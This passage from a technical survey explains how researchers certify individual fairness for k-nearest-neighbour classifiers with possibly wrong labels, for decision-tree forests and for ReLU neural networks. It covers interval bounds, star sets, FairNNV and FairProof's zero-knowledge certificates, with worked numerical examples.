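where C(|T|, m) is the number of ways to choose m training points. For 1,000 records, two labels and n = 10, this is more than 10²³.

Correcting a label does not move a training point, so the distance ranges and the possible neighbours stay the same. Only the vote changes. Each correction can take one vote from y and give it to the rival, which narrows the lead by two, so the condition becomes

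c < K − |S| − 2n.

With n = 1 in the example, the left side is still 1 and the right side is now 0. The certifier returns "unknown" because correcting one label could change a two-to-one vote for y into a two-to-one vote for y′.

### How wrong labels affect K

A wrong label far from an input can also change the input's prediction by affecting the choice of K. Developers usually choose K by cross-validation. They split the training data into groups, predict the labels in each group from the data in the others, and keep the K with the lowest average error. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, give an example in which a bad training point outside an input's three nearest neighbours raises the chosen K from 3 to 5, which changes the prediction. They call an earlier certifier unsound because it considered only bad points near the input.

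The fairness certifier deals with this by bounding the cross-validation error of each candidate K. For the upper bound, it counts a held-out record as an error if changing up to n of its neighbours' labels could turn the vote against the record's own label. For the lower bound, it counts a record only if no such change could make the vote correct. Suppose a record has ten neighbours, of which two share its label and the others split four and four between two other labels. With n = 2, switching one neighbour from each of the other labels to the record's label gives it a win by four votes to three and three, so the error is not certain. If only one neighbour shares the record's label and the others split five and four, two changes give its label at most three votes. That leaves at least seven votes between the other two labels, so one of them has at least four and the error is certain.

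The certifier then selects the possible values of K in much the same way as it selected the possible neighbours. Li and colleagues give an example with four candidate values whose errors lie in the ranges 0.1 to 0.2, 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.4, and 0.3 to 0.5. The smallest upper bound is 0.2, so cross-validation could never select the last two candidates, whose errors are at least 0.3. The certifier repeats the vote check for each remaining K and issues a certificate only if all of them pass.

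The procedure cannot certify any input if cross-validation considers values of K below 2n. When K is at most 2n, n corrections can overturn or tie even a unanimous vote, so the vote check always fails. The procedure also never rules out a K below 2n, because n changes among so few neighbours could correct the prediction for any held-out record, which makes the lower bound on the error 0. Li and colleagues set n to 50 for Adult and still certify many inputs, so either their search skipped every K below 100 or their program differs from the algorithm they print.

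The printed algorithm also seems to omit one case. It changes labels among a held-out record's neighbours but never the record's own label, which could be wrong too. Suppose K = 5 predicts one record correctly and K = 31 predicts it incorrectly, while both predict every other record correctly, all by wide margins. The algorithm discards K = 31. But if that one record's label is wrong, correcting it makes K = 31 the better choice, and new applicants near the record may then get a different prediction. The certifier could therefore issue a false certificate. For groups of equal size, a simple fix is to widen each error range at both ends by n divided by the number of training records.

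### Comparison with brute force

Li and colleagues compared their certifier with enumeration to measure how many fair inputs the certifier misses. They used two small datasets, Salary (52 records) and Student (649 records), with gender as the protected attribute. They set n to 1 so that, for enumeration, they only had to retrain the classifier for each single label that might be wrong.

| Dataset and property | Truly fair | Certified | Fair inputs that the certifier found | Time, enumeration and certifier | Speed-up |
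|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, label-flipping | 50.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 1.7 s and 0.2 s | 8.5 times |
| Salary, label-flipping and gender | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% | 1.5 s and 0.2 s | 7.5 times |
| Student, label-flipping | 70.8% | 60.0% | 84.7% | 23.0 s and 0.2 s | 115 times |
| Student, label-flipping and gender | 58.5% | 44.6% | 76.2% | 25.2 s and 0.2 s | 126 times |

(The paper's own table gives the last speed-up as 116, but the running times and the paper's text give 126.)

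On average, the certifier certified 81.9% of the fair inputs. That average gives Salary as much weight as Student, although the Salary percentages seem to come from about six test inputs. If so, the perfect score in the second row means it certified two out of two fair inputs. The Student percentages are consistent with a test set of 65, in which it would have certified 39 of 46 fair inputs in the label-flipping test and 29 of 38 when gender could also change. The Student results are better evidence, but they cover only one dataset and one wrong label.

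The label-flipping rows also show where the certifier loses some of its precision. In that test the applicant is fixed, so the distances are exact and the certifier uses the true neighbours. For a given K, the vote check is then exact too, apart from ties, so nearly all of the missed inputs must come from how the certifier handles K. For each held-out record, it assumes that all n wrong labels are among that record's neighbours, although the same n labels can't be among every record's neighbours. It then allows another n wrong labels in the final vote, even if changing K already required all n.

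Enumeration could not check epsilon-fairness with a positive ε, so the comparison leaves out the part of the method that depends most on approximation. When Li and colleagues also let the numerical features vary, the certified share on Student fell further, to 32.3%. Their experiment cannot show how many of the inputs that lost certification were actually unfair.

### Ranges that hide the order of the neighbours

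The loss at a positive ε comes from comparing ranges that the certifier computed separately. Suppose that ε is 2 and that the first four points in the K = 3 example differ from the applicant in only one feature, all in the same direction, by 27.4, 32.1, 37.3 and 39.2. These values produce the ranges in the table. The ranges of t₃ and t₄ overlap, but every similar applicant is 1.9 closer to t₃ than to t₄. The overlap comes from comparing the farthest distance to t₃ with the nearest distance to t₄, and no similar applicant is at both distances.

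The three real neighbours are therefore always t₁, t₂ and t₃, all labelled y. If K stays at 3, one wrong label still leaves y with two of the three votes, so the prediction is fair with n = 1 even though the certifier returned "unknown". If t₁ were the point labelled y′ instead, the certifier would also return "unknown", but correctly, because one more wrong label among the three neighbours would reverse the prediction.

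An exact method would have to compare the two distances for the same applicant. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, use the fact that for Euclidean distance this comparison is linear. An input x is at least as near to a as to c exactly when

(a − c) · x ≥ ½ (a − c) · (a + c),

which says that x lies on a's side of the plane halfway between the two points. In the example, the halfway point between t₃ and t₄ is 38.25 away from the applicant, and the similar set extends only 2. A similar set with a separate limit for each feature is also a list of linear conditions once the protected values are fixed. A program can thus take any group of K training points and find out by linear programming, a standard and fast technique, whether they are the nearest K for some similar applicant.

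An exact search is difficult because there are so many possible groups of K neighbours. The algorithm of Barceló and colleagues divides the inputs with a given label into as many as N²ᴷ regions for N training points, which is about 10²⁸ for the 649 records of Student and K = 5. They also prove that finding a counterexample within a given Euclidean distance is W[1]-hard in K. Under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, the exponent in any algorithm's running time must therefore grow with K. The problem is NP-complete for Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences, which Li and colleagues also mention as an option. These results concern similar sets that limit the total distance, not each feature separately, but they explain why a fast certifier would use only ranges. The ranges can also make an exact search practical. In the K = 3 example, they leave four candidates,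 so there are only four possible groups of three.

Later certifiers recover some of the lost precision. *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation* (Ranzato, 2024) describes a method that covers individual fairness and can replace intervals with zonotopes, shapes that record how several quantities vary together. *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) presents a certifier that is both sound and complete. It divides the input space into boxes and builds a graph of which training points are closer to the input than others. The paper reports that it certifies significantly more inputs than earlier methods and still scales to widely used datasets. The paper addresses robustness, but running the certifier separately for each combination of protected values would also decide fairness.

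This added precision doesn't help with the labels, where searching for counterexamples may be more useful. Li and colleagues' testing tool handles datasets from which up to n bad points should be removed. It first tries a quick proof. If the proof fails, it narrows down which removals could change the prediction and tries those. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, with n = 150, it reached a definite verdict on every test input, compared with 36% for their earlier certifier and 10% for a rival one. Part of this advantage comes from being able to return "violated", which neither older program could do. A fairness version would have to search through similar applicants and possible label errors at the same time.

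## Certifying decision trees and forests

A decision tree classifies an input by testing single features, such as whether income is at most 45,000 dollars, rather than by computing distances as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. Each result leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds a label. Intervals can describe exactly which feature values pass or fail each test.

In *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Ranzato and Zanella (2020) presented Silva, a verifier that uses this. They built it to check stability, and Ranzato and colleagues applied it to fairness.

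### Which leaves the similar set can reach

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a tree that has four leaves. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Leaf | Conditions on the path to it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income above 45 | approve |
| 2 | income at most 45, woman | refuse |
| 3 | income at most 45, man, debts at most 20 | approve |
| 4 | income at most 45, man, debts above 20 | refuse |

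Let ε be 2 for income and debts, and take a woman with an income of 48 and debts of 15. Silva represents her similar set as a box, with one interval per feature: income from 46 to 50, debts from 13 to 17, and either sex. It then checks every leaf and marks it as reachable if the box overlaps the leaf's conditions in each feature. Only leaf 1 is reachable, so everyone similar to her gets the loan.

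For a man with an income of 42 and debts of 15, the box reaches leaves 2 and 3. Their labels differ, and a woman with the same income and debts is a counterexample. For a woman with an income of 42 and debts of 30, the box reaches leaves 2 and 4, but both are labelled "refuse", so Silva certifies the decision to refuse her as fair.

For a tree like this one, the method is sound and complete. The conditions on a path limit each feature to an interval, so the inputs that reach a leaf form a box too. If this box and the similar set overlap in every feature, picking one value from each overlap gives an input that belongs to the similar set and reaches the leaf. Silva therefore marks exactly the leaves that similar people can reach.

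The argument works only if each split tests a single feature. If a tree tests whether income minus debts is at most 25, the boundary is diagonal and the leaf is no longer a box. Ranzato and Zanella suggest richer shapes for such trees, for example octagons, which can also represent limits on the sum or difference of two features.

The similar set must be a box as well. If the definition limits the total Euclidean distance, the similar set is a ball, and the smallest box around it has corners that contain no similar people. Silva would then still be sound but could raise false alarms. Some more complicated definitions produce boxes. In one that Ranzato and colleagues use for the Adult data, people aged up to 37 are similar if their ages differ by at most 2.63 years, people over 37 are similar if theirs differ by at most 5.26 years, and nobody is similar to a person on the other side of 37.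 The similar set of a 36-year-old then covers the interval from 33.37 to 37. However, this definition doesn't limit how differently a model may treat 37-year-olds and 38-year-olds.

### Stacking the trees of a forest

Most tree models in use are forests, which combine many trees by voting or by adding up scores. Checking each tree separately can fail to certify a forest that treats similar people alike. Suppose a bank adds the scores of two trees and approves a loan if the total is above zero. The first tree gives −1 for incomes up to 45 and +2 for higher ones. The second gives +2 for incomes up to 46 and −1 for higher ones. If an applicant earns 45.5 and ε is 1, the similar set reaches both leaves of both trees. Adding the lowest score from each tree gives −2, but no applicant can have this total, because it requires an income that is both at most 45 and above 46. The actual total is 4 for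 incomes above 45 and up to 46, and 1 for the rest of the similar set, so the bank approves everyone in it.

Silva avoids this mistake by treating the forest as a single tree. It places a copy of the second tree under every leaf of the first, a copy of the third under every leaf of those copies, and so on. Each leaf of the stacked tree combines the conditions of one leaf from each original tree. In the example, one of the four combined leaves has contradictory conditions, so no input can reach it. The stacked tree still splits on single features, so the argument for exactness holds.

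In a forest, the number of leaf combinations multiplies with each tree. Fifty trees with eight leaves each have 8⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁵. Many are contradictory, but no known method finds the rest quickly in every case. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) points out that robustness verification for tree ensembles is NP-hard and that Silva has no formal limit on its running time.

Silva therefore builds only the parts of the stacked tree it needs. It starts with the whole similar set and adds up the lowest and highest scores each tree can give there. If these totals leave only one possible label, the work is finished. If they rule out the applicant's own label, the whole region consists of counterexamples. Otherwise Silva cuts the region along the leaves of the next tree and repeats the calculation for each piece. It first cuts the example at an income of 45. The total is 1 below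 the cut and between 1 and 4 above it, so Silva can certify the applicant without cutting at 46. Once Silva has gone through every tree, each remaining piece lies inside a single leaf of each tree and has an exact score.

The order in which Silva examines the pieces affects only its speed. It uses a best-first search, which estimates how likely each piece is to contain a counterexample and examines the most likely ones first. This can save a lot of time when the forest is unfair to the applicant, but when the forest is fair, Silva still has to rule out a counterexample in every piece.

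Silva also remains sound under a time limit. When time runs out, the labels it has not excluded still include every label the forest actually gives, so it can return "unknown" but never a false certificate. Ranzato and Zanella account for these unknown cases by reporting stability as a range. With a limit of one second per image, a forest of 50 trees was stable on 43.1% of a set of handwritten digits, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. Only the lower end, 41.6%, counts as certified.

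### A person with no colour

Categorical attributes such as race cause a different problem. Developers usually one-hot encode them, which means using one column for each possible value and putting a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. If race may vary, a plain box has to give each column the interval from 0 to 1. With five columns, the box has 32 corners, but only five are valid encodings.

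Ranzato and colleagues illustrate this with a feature called colour, which is either white or black, and a forest of two trees. The first tree returns the label ℓ₁ if the white column is above 0.5 and ℓ₂ otherwise. The second returns ℓ₂ if the black column is above 0.5 and ℓ₁ otherwise. Both trees give a white person ℓ₁. But the box also contains the point (0, 0), which has no colour and so cannot represent a real person. The trees disagree at this point, and the vote is a tie. Silva reports that the forest is unfair to white people and returns this point as the counterexample.

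The evidence is wrong, but the verdict is right here because both trees give a black person ℓ₂. The example would become a false alarm if the second tree instead returned ℓ₁ when the black column is above 0.5 and ℓ₂ otherwise, with a tie counting as ℓ₁.

| White column | Black column | Who this describes | Original forest | Changed forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a white person | ℓ₁ | ℓ₁ |
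| 0 | 1 | a black person | ℓ₂ | ℓ₁ |
| 0 | 0 | nobody | tie | ℓ₂ |
| 1 | 1 | nobody | tie | ℓ₁ |

The changed forest gives everyone ℓ₁, yet a plain box would still lead Silva to call it unfair because of the third row.

Ranzato and colleagues fix this by requiring every column of a category to be exactly 0 or 1 and the columns to sum to 1. The first constraint alone would allow (0, 0), and the second alone would allow (0.5, 0.5), which the trees treat exactly like (0, 0) because neither column is above 0.5. Together the constraints leave only (1, 0) and (0, 1). Silva then certifies the changed forest and still finds the original one unfair, this time with a real counterexample.

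With the repair, the similar set consists of an interval for each numerical feature and a list of allowed values for each categorical feature. A leaf is reachable if every interval overlaps with the leaf's conditions and every list has at least one value that satisfies them. The verdict is exact again, and unlike FairProof, Silva doesn't need a separate run for each combination of race and sex.

### How long verification takes

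Ranzato and colleagues measured the average time per test case for random forests on five datasets. The CAT relation changes only the categorical protected attributes, NOISE changes only numerical features, and NOISE-CAT combines the two.

| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | CAT (ms) | NOISE (ms) | NOISE-CAT (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1,427 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| German Credit | 5,743 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
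| Crime | 14,148 | 0.12 | 2,025.13 | 2,028.47 |
| COMPAS | 147,219 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Health | 2,558,676 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 3.10 |

For four of the five forests, a check takes a few milliseconds at most. The single trees that the same researchers trained for fairness have 2 to 84 leaves, and checking one takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

Crime is the exception. Its NOISE-CAT check is slow, and the delay must come from the numerical features, because its CAT check is fast. Forest size can't explain the delay, since the Health forest has 181 times as many leaves and its NOISE-CAT check is about 650 times faster. The time depends on how many combinations of leaves the similar set can reach, and that number grows quickly when many numerical features can cross thresholds at once.

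The average time may also hide a few very hard cases. Ranzato and Zanella used measurements from electric drives to test a boosted forest, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. With 30 trees of depth 7, the average was 2.5 seconds per case, but the hardest tenth of the cases took about 99% of the total, and one took almost 14 minutes. With 15 trees, the whole test set took 13 seconds instead of nearly seven hours.

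*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) makes verification easier by changing the forest. It proposes "large-spread" forests, in which different trees never split the same feature at nearby values, so a small change to one feature can affect only one tree. On handwritten digits, the paper's own verifier checked such a forest in 129 seconds. Silva took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest and left 168 images undecided even with 100 gigabytes of memory. The paper is about robustness, but large-spread forests should also make fairness easier to certify when the protected attribute has two values. For example, two trees in such a forest can't both split on sex, because both would have to split at the same value.

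### Beyond the test points

Silva checks one person at a time, whereas *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) looks for general conditions under which a forest is fair. One example is a guarantee that gender never affects the decision for customers who earn more than $4,000 a month.

The method first computes a list of boxes that together contain every input whose prediction might change with the protected attribute. It then searches for short conditions that avoid all of these boxes. Suppose there are two boxes. In one, feature x₁ is between 1 and 5 and x₂ is between 3 and 8. In the other, x₁ is between 4 and 7 and x₂ is between 2 and 6. The condition x₁ > 7 avoids both boxes, so it guarantees fairness. The condition x₁ > 5 avoids only the first box and x₂ > 6 only the second, but an input that meets both conditions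 lies outside both boxes. Each round of the search combines conditions that do not avoid every box on their own. Stopping early can miss some fair inputs, but the conditions already found remain valid.

Calzavara and colleagues applied this to random forests of up to 13 trees, with sex as the protected attribute. For the largest forests, six rounds took about 30 minutes on Adult, five minutes on German Credit and 13 seconds on Health. On Adult and Health, the ten most useful conditions covered around 90% of the test cases.

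Calzavara and colleagues also compared the test data with 100,000 random inputs. For the largest Adult forest, at most 0.6% of the test cases could suffer discrimination, compared with at most 23.5% of the random inputs. For Health, the bounds were 2.0% and 25.9%. A high certified fraction on a test set may therefore be little evidence of fairness to people unlike those in it, and they note that minorities are often poorly represented in test data. However, many random inputs describe people who are unlikely to exist.

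This method covers only changes to the protected attribute, which is fairness at ε = 0. Zhao and colleagues allow a positive ε and measure what share of the whole input space is fair. Their tool, BoxQTE, looks for pairs of boxes that lie close together but have different labels. If ε is 2 and a forest approves incomes between 45 and 50 but refuses those just below 45, then the incomes from 45 to 47 are unfair. The tool adds up all such regions. At any point, it can give a lower bound on the fair share by treating everything it has not yet examined as unfair, and an upper bound by treating it all as fair.

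For boosted forests of 50 trees of depth 3, the two bounds met within ten minutes in all 25 settings, taking 131 seconds on average. Tolerance made the problem much harder. With sex as the protected attribute on Adult, the time rose from under 0.1 seconds at ε = 0 to 90 seconds when ε was a tenth of each numerical feature's range. Zhao and colleagues expect larger forests to be difficult because the number of boxes typically grows exponentially.

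Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, handle forests of up to 100 trees by estimating sensitivity instead of computing it exactly. The thresholds in a forest divide the input space into finitely many regions, and all inputs in a region get the same score. For example, two thresholds on each of two features create nine regions. Their tool, XCount, estimates the number of regions in which changing chosen features can shift the score by more than a set amount. In the experiments, the estimate had to be within 10% of the true number with at least 90% probability. XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within half an hour each, compared with 721 for the best alternative.

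Such an estimate can help a developer compare two forests, but it is not a certificate for any individual. It also gives every region the same weight, whether thousands of applicants fall into it or none. The experiments tested randomly chosen features rather than protected ones and let them cross only one threshold, so they measure how well the method scales, not the fairness of the forests.

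## Certifying a neural network around one person

A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results to a constant called its bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The usual choice in this field is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The last layer gives a score for each label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. With two labels, a single score is enough, and the network predicts the positive label if the score is at least zero.

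Like a forest, a ReLU network divides the input space into regions. Within a region, each neuron stays either active, passing on its sum, or inactive, outputting zero, so the whole network reduces to one weighted sum like the bank's score. Because each neuron combines many features, the regions have slanted sides, unlike a forest's boxes. The number of regions can also grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that complete verification of local robustness is NP-hard for neural networks. A certifier must therefore either return some "unknown" verdicts or risk impractically long running times.

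### One robustness check for each combination

The reduction Yadav and colleagues use in FairProof works with any robustness verifier. The certifier fixes each combination of protected values in turn, and the verifier must prove that the person's label holds throughout the region where the other features vary by up to ε. This region is a box if each feature has its own limit, and a ball if the limit applies to the total Euclidean distance. The label must be the same across all the regions, not just constant within each one, because otherwise a bank that approved every man and refused every woman would pass.

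If the protected attributes have m₁, m₂, …, mₖ possible values, this takes m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ calls to the verifier. The earlier example, with two sexes and five races, takes ten calls per person. Adding age, with 74 whole-number values from 17 to 90, raises that to 740. When ε is 0, each region is a single record, so the certifier can run the network 740 times and compare the labels instead of calling a verifier.

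A cheaper option is to make a single call with a box in which the protected attributes vary too. This is sound, but like the plain box for the forest with a colour feature, it includes inputs that describe nobody. Suppose s is 0 for women and 1 for men, and a network computes

0.2 − ReLU(s) + 2 × ReLU(s − 0.5).

The score is 0.2 for both sexes, so the network treats them alike. At s = 0.5, however, the score is −0.3. Even an exact verifier would report a violation if it let s take any value from 0 to 1, and its counterexample would be an input with s = 0.5, which encodes neither sex.

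### Propagating intervals

The simplest verifier replaces every number in the network with an interval. Suppose a neuron has weights wᵢ and bias b, and its inputs lie between lᵢ and uᵢ. A positive weight makes the sum smallest when the input is smallest, and a negative weight makes it smallest when the input is largest. The bounds on the sum are therefore

lower bound = b + Σᵢ ( max(wᵢ, 0) × lᵢ + min(wᵢ, 0) × uᵢ )

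upper bound = b + Σᵢ ( max(wᵢ, 0) × uᵢ + min(wᵢ, 0) × lᵢ ).

A ReLU turns an interval from l to u into one from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0). Bounding each linear layer and ReLU in turn gives an interval that contains every score the network can produce on the region. This method, called interval bound propagation, takes little more computation than running the network a few times.

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, who use such bounds to repair unfair networks, illustrate the method with a network of two hidden neurons:

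h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

y = 1 − 0.1 × (h₁ + h₂).

The protected attribute x₁ ranges from 0 to 8. The person has x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0. Since ε is 1, x₂ ranges from −1 to 1. The person's score is 0.2, so the label is positive.

Both ReLU inputs lie between −6 and 14, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 14. If both are 14, the score is 1 − 2.8 = −1.8, and if both are 0, it is 1. The verifier therefore computes a range from −1.8 to 1.

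The score's true range is narrower, from −0.6 to 1. When both neurons are active, x₂ cancels and h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 16. When only one is active, the sum is at most 12. The network is unfair to this person, since changing only x₁, from 4 to 8, lowers the score to −0.6. But the value −1.8 is not evidence of this, because h₁ reaches 14 only if x₂ is 1, and h₂ reaches 14 only if x₂ is −1. The verifier has combined values that no one person could produce, as it did when the bank's program used an applicant's income in two separate lines.

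If the output bias is 2 instead of 1, every score rises by 1. The true range runs from 0.4 to 2, so everyone in the similar set gets the positive label and the network is fair to this person. But the intervals run from −0.8 to 2, which includes negative scores, so the verdict is "unknown".

Fixing the protected attribute does not help here. When x₁ is 8, both neurons still have an upper bound of 14, and the lower bound on the score stays at −0.8. Splitting the range of x₂ into four equal parts gives a tighter bound. If x₂ lies between 0 and 0.5, h₁ is at most 11 and h₂ at most 8, so the score is at least 0.1. The same bound holds for x₂ between 0.5 and 1 and, by symmetry, for the two negative quarters. Four interval calculations therefore certify the network. But with ten features instead of one, splitting each range into four would produce more than a million boxes.

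### Bounds that remember the inputs

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by a formula in the inputs instead of by two numbers. The sum in a neuron is already linear, so only the ReLU needs approximating. If the sum z lies between l and u and these have the same sign, the ReLU either leaves z unchanged or replaces it with 0, and both are linear. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU's graph has a bend at zero. A straight line through its two endpoints lies above the graph everywhere in between, which gives

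ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l).

From below, the verifier can use either 0 or z, since the ReLU is never smaller than either.

In the example, l is −6 and u is 14, so the slope is 14/20 = 0.7 and the upper bounds are

h₁ ≤ 0.7 × (x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2

h₂ ≤ 0.7 × (x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2.

When the verifier adds the upper bounds on h₁ and h₂, x₂ cancels, leaving h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.4x₁ + 8.4, which is at most 19.6. With an output bias of 2, the score is at least 0.04, so the verifier can certify the network. The true minimum score is higher, at 0.4.

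For deeper networks, many verifiers build on an algorithm called CROWN, which Zhong and colleagues describe in detail. CROWN works backwards from the score, which it writes as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons. It replaces each neuron with one of its two lines. For a lower bound on the score, it uses the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where the weight is negative. It then substitutes the weighted sums of the layer before and repeats these steps until only the input features remain, which makes the worst case as easy to find as it was for the bank's formula.

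The lines for a layer depend on the range of its sums, so CROWN has to do a backward pass for every layer in turn. With m layers of n neurons, the time grows polynomially, in proportion to m²n³, so doubling the width of the network multiplies the time by about eight. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, CROWN took 0.44 seconds per image on an image classifier with 2.9 million parameters. CROWN is incomplete, and it can't reliably show that a claim is false.

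### Star sets

A star set is a way to describe a region exactly while it passes through a network. *NNV3* defines it by a centre c, directions v₁ to vₘ, and a list of linear conditions on the coefficients α₁ to αₘ. The set contains every point

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q.

The matrix P and the vector q specify the linear conditions. In the example, the centre is (4, 0), the directions are (4, 0) and (0, 1), and each coefficient lies between −1 and 1. This describes the same box as before, with x₁ = 4 + 4α₁ and x₂ = α₂.

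To pass a star through the weighted sums of a layer, a verifier only needs to transform the centre and the directions. In the example, the centre becomes (4, 4) and the directions become (4, 4) and (6, −6), while the conditions on the coefficients stay the same. The two sums are now 4 + 4α₁ + 6α₂ and 4 + 4α₁ − 6α₂. Since α₂ appears in both with opposite signs, they can't both be 14, so the star excludes the impossible combination that made the interval bound too loose.

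A ReLU whose sum can have either sign splits the star in two. One part gets the extra condition that the sum is at least zero and otherwise stays as it is. The other gets the condition that the sum is at most zero, and the verifier sets that neuron's coordinate to zero in the centre and in every direction. Two such neurons produce up to four stars. With an output bias of 2, these are the lowest scores:

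| Active neurons | Total of h₁ and h₂ | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁, at most 16 | 0.4 |
| Only h₁ | x₁ + 6x₂, at most 12 | 0.8 |
| Only h₂ | x₁ − 6x₂, at most 12 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0, at the single point x₁ = x₂ = 0 | 2 |

The verifier finds each minimum by linear programming. The lowest, 0.4, is the true minimum. With the original bias of 1, the first star would have a minimum of −0.6 at α₁ = 1, which corresponds to x₁ = 8. The exact method therefore gives a real counterexample when the network is unfair.

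The disadvantage is that splitting can produce up to 2ᴺ stars for N neurons, although most sign combinations are usually unreachable. The approximate mode avoids this by keeping a single star. For each neuron whose sum can have either sign, it adds a coefficient for the neuron's output and requires that output to lie in the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the line above it. In the example, this gives a lower bound of 0.04, the same as linear relaxation.

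One way to compare the methods is to vary the output bias. The network gives every input in the similar set the positive label once the bias reaches 1.6, but some methods can prove this only at a larger bias.

| Method | Smallest bias at which it certifies the network |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.8 |
| Intervals, with x₁ fixed at each value in turn | 2.8 |
| Linear relaxation or one approximate star | 1.96 |
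| Intervals, with the range of x₂ cut into four | 1.9 |
| Linear relaxation, with x₁ fixed at each value in turn | 1.6 |
| Exact star sets | 1.6 |

Checking the protected values one by one does not improve the interval bounds, but it makes linear relaxation exact. When x₁ is 8, both neurons are active for every allowed x₂, so the verifier has no nonlinearity to approximate and x₂ cancels. Separate verifier calls can therefore be worth the extra computation even when the protected attribute is a number and a single box would contain no impossible values.

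### The FairNNV procedure

Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *FairNNV*, applied exact star sets to fairness, and NNV3 now includes their tool. For each person, FairNNV takes these steps:

1. It runs the network on the person's record and notes the label.
2. It switches the protected attribute to its other value, for example from male to female.
3. It builds a star set in which the numerical features vary by up to ε around the altered record.
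4. It passes the star through the network and collects all possible outputs.
5. It checks whether every output gives the original label.

The verdict is "fair", "not fair" or "unknown". Because the exact method does not approximate, "unknown" means the program ran out of time or memory. Tumlin and colleagues set a 600-second time limit.

FairNNV makes one call per person because it handles a single protected attribute with two values and compares the person only with people in the other group. In the bank example, this comparison is the test in which sex must differ. A second call without step 2 would cover people of the person's own sex and complete the certificate.

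Tumlin and colleagues used networks with up to about 200 neurons. For two networks trained on Adult, *NNV3* reports how the running time, in seconds, depends on ε:

| ε | Hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons | One hidden layer of 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 2.64 |
| 0.03 | 1.40 | 10.10 |
| 0.05 | 2.17 | 21.75 |
| 0.10 | 5.53 | 98.70 |

A wider similar set makes more sums cross zero, and each crossing can double the number of stars. At ε = 0.10, the second network takes about 18 times as long as the first, although it has only about twice as many hidden neurons.

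*NNV3* labels these times as seconds per person. But Tumlin and colleagues report that checking 100 people at ε = 0 took 0.617 and 0.556 seconds on an older processor, with what appear to be the same two networks, so the *NNV3* figures may also be totals for the whole sample. The growth with ε is the same either way.

The tool's documentation, VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, recommends the approximate mode for larger networks. In that mode, a verdict of "unknown" can also mean that the approximation was too loose.

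### The largest epsilon for one person

FairProof, a system by Yadav and colleagues, measures ε as Euclidean distance over all unprotected features. It uses GeoCert, a 2019 algorithm by Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, to find the largest ε it can certify for a customer. GeoCert explores the network's regions outwards from the customer.

GeoCert starts in the region that contains the customer's record and computes the distance from the record to each of the region's sides, called facets. It puts the facets in a queue and takes out the nearest. If this facet lies on the decision boundary, the search ends, and its distance is the answer. Otherwise GeoCert enters the region on the other side, adds that region's facets to the queue, and again takes out the nearest one. It can therefore stop before examining most of the regions. FairProof repeats the search for each combination of protected values and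 reports the smallest distance.

In the example with an output bias of 2, suppose x₁ takes whole-number values from 0 to 8 and x₂ can be any number. The hardest case is x₁ = 8. GeoCert starts at x₂ = 0, where both neurons are active. The nearest facets are at x₂ = ±1.33, where one of the neurons becomes inactive but the label stays the same. Beyond these facets, the score falls as x₂ moves farther from zero and reaches zero at x₂ = ±2, so the distance to the nearest label change is 2. Intervals could not certify this network even at ε = 1.

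Computing the exact distance to a facet requires solving an optimisation problem. FairProof instead computes the distance to the endless flat surface on which the facet lies. If that surface is given by a · x = b, the distance from the customer's record x* is

|b − a · x*| / ‖a‖,

where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a. This is never more than the distance to the facet, but it can be considerably less. Suppose the customer is at (0, 0) and the facet is the part of the line x = 3 that lies between the heights 4 and 8. The line is 3 away, while the nearest point of the facet, (3, 4), is 5 away. Yadav and colleagues prove that the search still returns a lower bound on the true ε. A customer may thus receive a smaller number than the network deserves, but not a larger one.

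A certified radius limits the Euclidean distance the whole input can move, rather than the change in each feature. If each of d features can move by up to e, the input can move by as much as e√d. A certified radius of 0.9 over nine features therefore covers changes of only up to 0.3 in each feature when all nine can move at once.

### Proving the result without showing the model

A bank may want to give its customers certificates but keep its model secret. Customers then can't repeat the calculation, and a dishonest bank could invent the number or use a different model for each customer. FairProof addresses this with two cryptographic tools. A commitment is a short string that the bank computes from the model's weights and publishes before it serves any customers. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the bank can't later find other weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof then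 lets the bank prove to a customer that a statement about the hidden weights is true without revealing anything else about them.

Proving every step of an ordinary program in this way would be very slow, so Yadav and colleagues reduce the search to a few facts that are cheap to check:

- The first region contains the customer's record and belongs to the committed network.
- The bank has computed the distances to the facets correctly.
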